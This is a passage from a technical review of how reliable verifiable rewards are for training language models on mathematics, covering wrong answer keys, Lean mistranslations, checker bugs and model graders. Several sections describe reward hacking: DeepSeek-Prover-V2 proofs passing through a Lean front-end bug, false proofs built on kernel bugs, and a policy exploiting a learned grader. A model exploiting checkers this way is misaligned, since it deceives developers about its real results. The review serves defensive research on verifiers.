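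The remaining 12% of problems could have wrong keys or could be too hard for the model, and the screen doesn't distinguish the two cases. Discarding them would remove difficult problems with correct keys. Allowing more attempts would save some of these, but it would also give the model more chances to match a wrong key by chance, and the problem would then count as verified.

When a problem has no human-written answer, developers may use a model's answer as the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answer each of their generated problems eight times, and kept a problem only if at least five answers agreed. This removes many unreliable reference answers, but five answers can share the same mistake. It also removes problems that the model answers inconsistently, which are probably among the hardest.

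Answer matching can also mark correct answers wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Either the reference answer was incomplete or the matcher had failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

These audits give good reason to distrust the reference answers in difficult datasets, but they don't show that the error rate rises steadily with difficulty. They used different methods and counted different faults, and only the FrontierMath figures compare two levels of difficulty within one audit. In that comparison, the error rate was no higher at the harder level. Errors in harder problems are still more difficult to find, because fewer people can check the answers and each check takes longer.

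### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With a correct reference and a perfect matcher, a response can still earn the reward without solving the problem. For example, suppose the task is to find every prime $p$ for which $p^2 + 2$ is also prime. Trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 6, 11, 27 and 51, of which only 11 is prime. A model could stop there and answer 3, which is correct. But it hasn't shown that no larger prime works. (The missing argument is that the square of any other prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so $p^2 + 2$ is divisible by 3.)

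Guessing of this kind probably matters more in advanced mathematics, where trying small cases may reveal the answer and most of the difficulty lies in the proof. Luong and colleagues similarly argue that guessing a short answer to an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem is often much easier than deriving it.

One study tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 60 that required full proofs. Human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The basic proof problems range up to medium IMO difficulty, and the advanced ones up to the hardest IMO level. The table shows results for some of the models, all from 2025, with proof scores as percentages of the available points.

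| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The proof scores and answer scores cover different problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many correct answers were lucky. Gemini Deep Think even scored higher on the basic proofs than on the short answers.

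Comparing models within each column is safer. DeepSeek R1 and o3 were almost equal on short answers, but R1 earned about half as many points as o3 on the basic proofs and less than a fifth as many on the advanced ones. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by more than seven points on short answers but scored lower on both sets of proofs. Short-answer scores therefore did not reflect large differences in the ability to write a valid proof, and the relative gap between R1 and o3 was larger on the harder problems. Some of the difference may be in presentation, since a model can reason correctly and still write an incomplete proof, especially if its training rewarded only answers.

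Measuring the effect directly requires grading the reasoning in the responses that earned the reward. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, discussed in the theory section, did this and found worse reasoning behind correct answers on problems the model rarely solved. This is the best evidence here that the gap grows with difficulty, but the study measures difficulty by one model's success rate rather than by human ratings.

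The same weakness is easier to see in multiple-choice questions, because researchers can remove the options without changing the problem. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with mathematics and engineering questions whose answers were complicated expressions. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B, and from 69.1% to 62.9% for o3. In one example, Qwen3-235B worked backward from the options to the right choice, but without them it made false assumptions and got the problem wrong. Lucky guesses account for some of the drop, but a reward for choosing the right option would also have reinforced working backward from the options.

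Problem writers can make answers harder to guess. For one olympiad problem that asked for every possible value of $k$, the experts working with Luong and colleagues transformed the equation and asked instead for all even integers $d$ that give an even number of solutions. In another problem, they replaced the general $n$ with a specific number, so that the answer was harder to guess from a pattern in small cases. Every model tested scored lower on the modified problems than on the originals, though some of the drop may come from memorized solutions that no longer applied.

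## Audits and case reports of formal proof checking

Unlike answer matching, a formal proof checker can't reward a lucky guess, because it examines every step of the argument. But the guarantee from Lean's kernel doesn't cover the translation of the problem into Lean or the separate program that reads Lean's output.

### From a problem to a score

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. To turn the theorem into a training task, a person or a model first writes it as a formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a false version that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still compiles the statement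 because it is well-formed.

The policy then writes a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, which simplify the goal or break it into parts. Lean's front end runs the tactics and assembles a fully explicit proof, which it passes to the kernel. Finally, an evaluation program reads Lean's output and records a pass or fail.

If the kernel has no bugs, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions it uses and the axioms the proof relies on. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this guarantee is narrow. It does not establish that the formal statement correctly translates the original problem, that the original problem was sound, or that the evaluation program read the verdict correctly.

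A bad translation can make a problem impossible to prove or easier than the original. The false version of Fermat's theorem has no valid proof, so every honest attempt at it fails. If a translation makes the problem easier, the kernel will accept proofs that don't solve the original. These proofs are false positives for the original problem, even though the kernel checked them correctly.

### An audit of five benchmarks

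Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems. Because people have copied and corrected these sets many times, the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total, many of them duplicates. It produced 4,833 findings, which is not a count of wrong problems. Most are warnings that something might be wrong. For example, 1,518 of them concern a division where the program couldn't prove that the divisor is never zero. (Lean defines division by zero as zero, so such a statement still compiles but may not mean what its writer intended.)

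A computer can confirm the fault in only 398 of the findings. Half of these are axioms in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a policy could cite it instead of proving anything. Most of the others are statements that have a counterexample or conditions that contradict each other.

One formal problem in the benchmark CombiBench was missing a condition. The original problem, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first formal version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are the same point, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false and can't be proved. The corrected version adds the condition and no longer counts each point as its own midpoint, an error that would have made the problem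 slightly easier.

The Lean translation of an olympiad problem about infinite words has contradictory conditions, so any conclusion can be proved from them. The problem concerns a repeating sequence of the letters a and b whose shortest period is $N$. To express "shortest", the translator wrote that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and by Lean's definition 0 is a period of every sequence, since shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines without addressing the actual question. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the statement.

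Subtraction causes similar trouble, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and $2 - 3$ is 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark is to prove that the set of numbers $a^2 + 1$ is a proper subset of the set of numbers $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. In ordinary arithmetic, the second set starts with 1, 2, 5 and 10. In Lean, $b^2 - 4b$ is 0 for every $b$ up to 4, so the second set no longer contains 1 or 2. The first set still contains 2, so the formal statement is false.

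Judging a translation is hard even for auditors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a textbook exercise in linear algebra whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They say the theorem needs this condition, but it also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean has, so the formal statement is more general than the exercise rather than wrong.

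The audit also tested whether language models can make these judgments. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. It did worst on errors of logical structure, such as contradictory conditions. Newer models are probably better, but the audit didn't test any.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two small provers had solved none of the originals; one solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, human corrections had made some weak statements stronger, and the provers' pass rates fell. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence of the quality of the individual statements.

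### Do translations get worse as the mathematics gets harder?

The audit's benchmarks range from school competitions to undergraduate textbooks, so its certified findings allow a rough comparison across these levels. The table uses one version of each benchmark and leaves out ProverBench's axioms.

| Benchmark | Level | Problems | Certified findings | Per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | School and olympiad | 488 | 13 | 2.7 |
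| FormalMath | Olympiad to undergraduate | 5,560 | 141 | 2.5 |
| ProverBench | AIME and textbooks | 325 | 9 | 2.8 |
| CombiBench | Combinatorics, up to olympiad | 100 | 1 | 1.0 |
| ProofNet, original version | Undergraduate | 371 | 5 | 1.3 |

Certified findings do not become more common as the level of the problems rises. The amount of review seems to matter more, since a corrected version of miniF2F from the company Harmonic had no certified findings. But the comparison is biased against finding a rise with level, because the audit is more likely to miss errors in undergraduate problems. It looks for counterexamples by trying small cases, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10, which works for school algebra but is useless for a theorem about abstract spaces.

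For research problems there are only individual cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a version of Problem 124, from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of open problems, that was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. Formal versions of other problems on the list omitted a condition or applied one to the wrong variable. These are the same errors as in the olympiad problems, but they were harder to spot because nobody knew how difficult a correct proof should be.

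In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the middle of the paper. So a paper can come with Lean code without its main theorem having been formally checked. OpenAI never claimed that the files state the main theorems, and the files look more unfinished than mistranslated, so the 13% isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

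The best reason to expect worse translations in research mathematics is the number of definitions involved. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, written by more than 700 contributors. School problems rarely need anything outside it. But Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and Xena describes an attempt that needed over 10,000 additional lines of code. A mistake in any relevant definition could change the meaning of the formal statement.

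In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The author considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

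If one of those definitions described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would reject every proof of it. A definition that was too loose would be more dangerous, because it could make the list longer and the theorem easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that a statement is not false, but much weaker evidence that it is not too easy. Most research problems a developer might train on have no proof yet, so even the first kind of evidence is missing.

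Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't predict how often translators fail in practice. Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This is a serious objection to using Lean to check a written argument. It matters less for rewards, because if the formal statement is faithful, any valid formal proof establishes the theorem, even if the prose is wrong.

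Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing problems that are easy to state, just as they can choose math problems with answers that are easy to match. For example, submissions to a new Lean leaderboard for AI systems should be hard theorems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib, and people review each statement before adding it.

### Invalid proofs that passed

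Even when a theorem is stated correctly, the software around the kernel can pass a proof that the kernel never accepted. This happened in 2025 with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of models trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. One Lean tactic searches the library for a result that would finish the current step. If it finds nothing, it leaves a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof has a gap. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a second, unrelated error could stop the front end before it printed the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean then reported no errors, although the kernel had never checked the theorem.

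Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three DeepSeek proofs that passed this way, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a difficult undergraduate competition. In one of the Putnam proofs, the placeholder stands in for the inequality that the problem asks for. The paper concludes that provers trained with reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The three proofs don't establish this, because they show that a model produced the exploit but not whether training had made it more common. A model could also easily stumble on this bug, because searching the library is natural to try when a proof is stuck. If that is how it happens, the bug would appear most often on problems that the model can't solve.

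On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. The conjecture says that if you start with a positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the definition's parameters before checking them. A proof could hide an invalid expression in one of those parameters and use it to derive a contradiction. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but the proof included a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers posted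 a fix within an hour of his report.

Users who want more certainty can run a second checker that someone else wrote. The main one, nanoda, did inspect the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but a version a week out of date also accepted the disproof because of a different bug, which its developer had just fixed. The proof was built to exploit both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had read the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that both checkers have to be up to date.

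Other bugs suggest that the first half of this conclusion is a little optimistic, because checkers written by different people can still make the same mistakes. A later Lean release note describes a bug that made the official kernel accept an invalid proof, which nanoda also accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, was probably not affected by that bug, but it shared the Collatz bug because it had copied part of the official kernel's design.

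Such bugs used to be rare. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported one in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, in its entire release history. The current kernel added features for speed and convenience, which introduced some errors. AI then made the errors easier to find. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, GPT-5.6 Sol helped find a kernel bug that the developers fixed on July 22, days before the Collatz disproof. An OpenAI researcher reported another after using the company's internal models.

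The third case is the least serious, although it looks the most alarming. After Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines, the security company Trail of Bits published a much shorter, invalid one. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that one of Lean's functions for handling text gave one result according to its logical definition and another when compiled into machine code. The two results contradict each other, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, can be proved from a contradiction.

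The kernel had made no mistake. Lean has an optional tactic that settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the result as correct, and it adds this assumption to the proof as an extra axiom. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have revealed it. An evaluation program that checks only for error messages would have passed the proof, while one that allows only the standard axioms would have rejected it.

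### Checking 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read carefully in a lifetime. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The statement is the part that people have to read, and it takes one line. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers, closely connected to the distribution of primes. The formal statement is that if zeta is 0 at a number $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. (The exception for 1 is there because zeta has no proper value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.)

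This statement was already in Mathlib before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding it as part of a larger project that also proved a classical theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. A wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have broken some of that project's proofs. It also helps that the people who wrote the statement were not the ones trying to prove it, and that experts in both Lean and number theory had since reviewed it.

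Each of the remaining checks guards against one way that a false proof could pass.

| Possible failure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Two programs compare its statement with Mathlib's | Both find an exact match |
| The proof relies on a hidden assumption | List every axiom it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Code in the proof files interferes with the checker | Export the proof as plain data and check that | Accepted |
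| Lean's kernel has a bug | Run checkers by other developers | Accepted |
| Lean's logic itself has a flaw | Run checkers that have been proved correct | Accepted |

The check in the second row would have caught the Fermat trick. The one in the fourth row was meant to catch bugs like the one in the Collatz case, and the one in the fifth is the strongest. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the surge of kernel bugs that summer led to con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. This guarantee depends on the axioms of set theory being sound. A second checker, con-ron, has a similar proof.

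*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a proof with 175,187 files, which came to 62 gigabytes of data when exported. On a large computer, nanoda checked all of it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with help from Claude, the AI that had found the proof. Dozens of other people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof, which eases the concern about Claude's involvement in the checks.

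These checks were no less reliable on longer proofs. A human referee gets tired and a model grader may lose track of the argument, but a sound kernel applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof is or how deep its ideas are. In programming contests, by contrast, solutions to harder problems could be wrong in more ways that the test suites could miss.

A checker is more likely to fail to finish on a longer proof. Five of the 175,187 files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation and passed only after Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition that the proof used. Xena's author ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

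If a famous theorem's proof is too large for one machine to check, somebody will find a bigger machine. In training, a program checks thousands of proofs under a fixed time limit, and a valid proof that exceeds the limit would normally receive no reward. The false negative rate could therefore rise on problems that need long proofs. This is the most direct way that harder proofs could make a formal checker less accurate, but none of these reports measures the effect, and training proofs are far shorter than 17 million lines.

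### Difficult proofs and difficult statements

The reliability of a formal reward depends mostly on the statement being proved. The Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture are both famously hard, but the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on a line, while the Hodge conjecture takes thousands of lines to state. If experts have reviewed a short statement built from well-tested definitions, a proof of it deserves about the same trust however long it took to find. A proof of a routine exercise in an area that Mathlib doesn't cover may deserve less.

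Goals that have no valid proof are an exception. Most mathematicians believe the Collatz conjecture, so a valid disproof probably doesn't exist. If it doesn't, a disproof can pass only through a fault in the checker. The same goes for a proof of any statement that is false because it was mistranslated. The audit found counterexamples to 55 statements in FormalMath, about 1% of the set. With a sound checker, trying to prove such statements only wastes computation, but with a faulty one, every reward for a proof goes to an exploit.

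Models don't seem to take this opportunity often. On the 20 impossible statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues later corrected, neither prover got a proof past the checker. But both were small models, and much stronger ones helped find the kernel bugs of 2026. As of December 2026, Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The DeepSeek proofs don't necessarily contradict this, because a model can benefit from a bug without looking for one.

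A famous conjecture also gets more scrutiny than a training problem. Experts examined Kumar's disproof at once because its conclusion was so implausible, and they isolated the bug within three days. A false proof of an obscure lemma would look like any other success, and a developer might never read it.

Many of the safeguards used for the Riemann hypothesis can run automatically during training. The Lean community's tool comparator takes a trusted file with the theorem's statement and checks that the policy's file proves exactly that theorem. The user lists the permitted axioms and can add nanoda as a second checker, according to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory. The Lean (2026) release notes for the Collatz fix say that the bug could be exploited even with comparator, and recommend also using the latest version of nanoda. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise developers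 to put the strictest available checks into the reward itself, because checking only the final results is too late to stop a policy from learning the exploit.

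## Controlled tests of model graders on hard solutions

Lean can only check proofs written in its own language, and most proofs by people and models are in ordinary prose. Developers use model graders for these proofs, for answers that matching rules can't compare, and for programming tasks without good tests, since a model grader can judge a program without running it.

Some graders are given a reference answer and only have to check whether the response matches it. Without a reference, a grader has to work out whether the solution is right, so we might expect it to grade poorly on problems it can't solve.

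### Correct answers to hard problems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested model graders that did not see reference answers. Its 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, each solved problems and graded solutions from all 15. The problems were 2,347 math questions, from grade-school exercises to the AIME, and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across models. They counted a response as correct if its final answer matched the reference answer.

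Graders rejected a larger share of correct responses as the problems got harder, in every subject and model family. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

One cause of grading errors is that graders tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. What is the probability that the bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag share a color, and the bags match only if he picks one of those two, so the answer is 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o rejected its solution because GPT-4o had calculated 1/5.

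A second model searched GPT-4o's written reasoning for mistakes of this kind and found them in 39.1% of its wrong rejections on hard problems. These mistakes are therefore a major cause, but more than half of the wrong rejections remain unexplained.

A grader that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than chance when there are only a few options. If there are three options and the grader always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every correct response and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because they match its answer. Recall is then 0 and the false positive rate is about 50%, so $J$, which is recall minus the false positive rate, is about −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found that graders performed worse than chance on hard reasoning questions with few options. Under the theory of random errors, a negative $J$ would train a policy away from correct answers.

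### Wrong answers from strong models

Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often most graders caught wrong responses, and the model that wrote the response mattered much more. To compare these models fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong response from each model per problem. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one.

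In another example, Qwen2.5-72B graded two wrong solutions to the same problem and caught only the one that contradicted itself. Two people each pick a random number from the first six primes, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36), for a total of 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and calculated 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its solution followed logically and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when grading the other solution.

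A grader rejects correct work when it can't solve the problem itself, and it accepts wrong work when nothing in the text looks wrong. Strong models make fewer of the errors that graders find most easily, which are contradictions and arithmetic mistakes.

Faulty reference answers could exaggerate the fall from 68% to 17%. If the reference is wrong, a correct response counts as an error, and a grader that accepts it appears to have missed that error. Strong models give more correct responses, so this would happen more often with their responses. Only a very large number of faulty references could explain the whole gap, though.

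A fall of this size is serious for training. Even if the grader accepted every correct response, $J$ would drop from 0.68 to 0.17. A policy also becomes a stronger solver as it trains, so a fixed grader could get worse at catching its errors even if the policy doesn't exploit the grader. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning.

### Graders that reason at length

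Zhou and colleagues also tested two graders that reason at length before giving a verdict, as many newer models do. On harder problems, these graders accepted fewer correct responses and caught fewer wrong ones. They may have caught fewer wrong ones partly because of the mix of solvers. Strong models rarely fail on easy problems, so most of the wrong responses there come from weak models and are easy to catch.

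Better solvers were reliably better graders on problems of medium difficulty, but using a more capable grader helped least on hard problems. On problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B was a considerably better solver than Qwen2.5-72B (about 60% against 40%), yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as graders. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected.

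### Grading with a reference answer

A grader that is given a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, labeled by people. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most of the other models lost between 5 and 19 percentage points. Because the set is balanced, Qwen3-32B's loss corresponds to a drop in $J$ from 0.92 to 0.58.

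The researchers also built a set of 1,000 hard-to-grade responses. They had five models grade about 1.45 million responses and sampled from those where the verdicts split three to two. People then labeled the sample and found that 709 responses were wrong.

| Grader | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
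| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Math-Verify (rules only) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row, calculated from the label counts, gives the score of a program that rejects every response. GPT-4o does barely better than this on the hard set. Math-Verify's score rises, probably because it rejects many responses and most responses in this set are wrong.

The sharpest falls are partly a result of how the hard set was selected. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the five models used to select it, and when five models split three to two, at least two must be wrong, so their average accuracy on the verdicts used for selection could not exceed 60%. GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b were not used in the selection, so their falls of 21 and 8 points are better evidence. Even these falls don't show that graders with a reference do worse on difficult mathematics, because common sources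 of error included answers with several values in a different order and unsimplified formulas, which can occur at any level.

A separate benchmark with the same name, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), does use difficult questions, with reference-based tests built around 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. The best specialized grader was right 96.5% of the time in chemistry and 89.1% overall, which implies only about 79% in mathematics. Specialized graders tended to miss valid variants of an answer. General models accepted more of these variants but risked accepting more wrong answers. The benchmark has no easy questions for comparison.

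### Choosing between programs

For code, *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested graders on two kinds of harder task separately. A grader reads a list of two to five programs that one model wrote for the same contest problem, and has to pick the only one that passes every test. The researchers trained graders of three sizes on easy lists, where the wrong programs pass fewer than half of the tests. They then tested the graders on lists where the wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests, and on lists by stronger models where the wrong programs still pass fewer than half.

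Writing out reasoning before the verdict helped graders most on the near-correct programs. It made little difference to the smallest graders (1.5 billion parameters) but was essential for the largest (14 billion). Sampling several verdicts and combining them gave only modest gains and couldn't make up for weaker training.

These lists are hard because the programs are so similar, and the problems may be no harder than those in the other lists. The programs are shorter on average than those in the easy lists (186 tokens against 236). The format also helps the grader by guaranteeing that one program is right. In training on hard problems, every program in a group may be wrong, and a grader that always picks one would then reward a wrong program.

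### Olympiad proofs marked by experts

All of these studies judge a solution by its final answer or by tests. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well graders judge proofs. It uses step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They failed any step that lacked a sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and 42% of the steps failed.

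Pandit and colleagues then compared 29 graders with the experts. GPT-5 was the best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps and 89.7% on whole solutions, which count as wrong if any step is wrong. Weaker graders failed by approving nearly everything. We can recover each grader's underlying rates for steps from the ordinary and harmonic averages given in the paper.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
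|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

GPT-4o did the opposite on hard problems with short answers, where it rejected half of the correct responses. A grader may approve a proof it can't follow because, unlike with a short-answer problem, it has no final answer to compare with its own result.

The errors that graders accept are often gaps in the argument. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the grader Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. On another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and the same grader approved it.

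Even GPT-5's accuracy might not be enough for training on problems this hard. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. If GPT-5 graded work from a policy with that success rate, and made errors at its average rates, only 28% to 44% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. The range is wide because the two averages don't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. For Claude's own solutions the share is probably higher, because its mistakes were the easiest to catch. Gemini's were the hardest, even for Gemini. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding about strong solvers, and the labels here come from experts who read every step.

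Two graders were much worse at finding the first error in a solution on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, an older benchmark that includes many school-level problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, while Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. Hard2Verify has harder problems, but it also has solutions from stronger solvers and far more proofs, so we can't attribute all of the drop to difficulty.

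When the three models graded their own solutions, they nearly always judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but it is a very low bar. A grader that approves every step already matches the share of steps written correctly, and it exceeds that share if it flags more incorrect steps than correct ones.

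Longer reasoning improved the graders. On a scale where 100 is perfect, gpt-oss-120b scored 61 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model made almost no difference, which suggests that the model repeated the same mistakes.

### Training the grader along with the prover

If a fixed grader falls behind as the policy improves, one remedy is to keep improving the grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained alternately to write and to grade prose proofs.

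The developers first train a grader to find faults in proofs. They add a check on its criticisms, which they call meta-verification, because a grader can correctly reject a bad proof but cite a fault that isn't there. A grader that invents faults would also reject good proofs. The prover then learns to look for and fix faults in its own work before submitting it. As the prover improves, its proofs become harder to label, so the developers use more computation to grade them and train the grader further on the resulting labels, with no human marking at this stage.

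DeepSeek reports that checking the criticisms removed most of the invented faults, and that the finished model performs strongly on competition mathematics. The competition results are good evidence that the whole system produces better proofs, but less direct evidence about the accuracy of the automatic labels. A prover can improve even if its grader makes many mistakes, as long as $J$ stays positive and the policy doesn't learn to exploit the errors.

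The method is weakest on the hardest proofs, where the grading system produces its own training labels. More computation should remove mistakes that vary between attempts, but it won't remove a mistake the grader makes every time, and training on the resulting label would reinforce that mistake. The failure of majority voting in Hard2Verify suggests that such mistakes are common, at least in a small grader, though spending the extra computation on longer reasoning might work better. *DeepSeekMath-V2* acknowledges that "significant challenges remain" and presents research-level mathematics as a goal.

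### A more accurate grader that the policy exploited

Training a grader can also make it a worse source of rewards. In the training runs of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a grader's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgments. The paper fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to compare answers with references, then tested it on responses that a rule-based program had rejected, where a model grader could add the most. Fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

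They then used each version to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The rule-based program checked every response first, and the model grader rechecked the ones it rejected. The table shows each policy's average score on six math benchmarks at the best point of its run.

| Checker | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules and the original model | 57.3% |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 55.6% |

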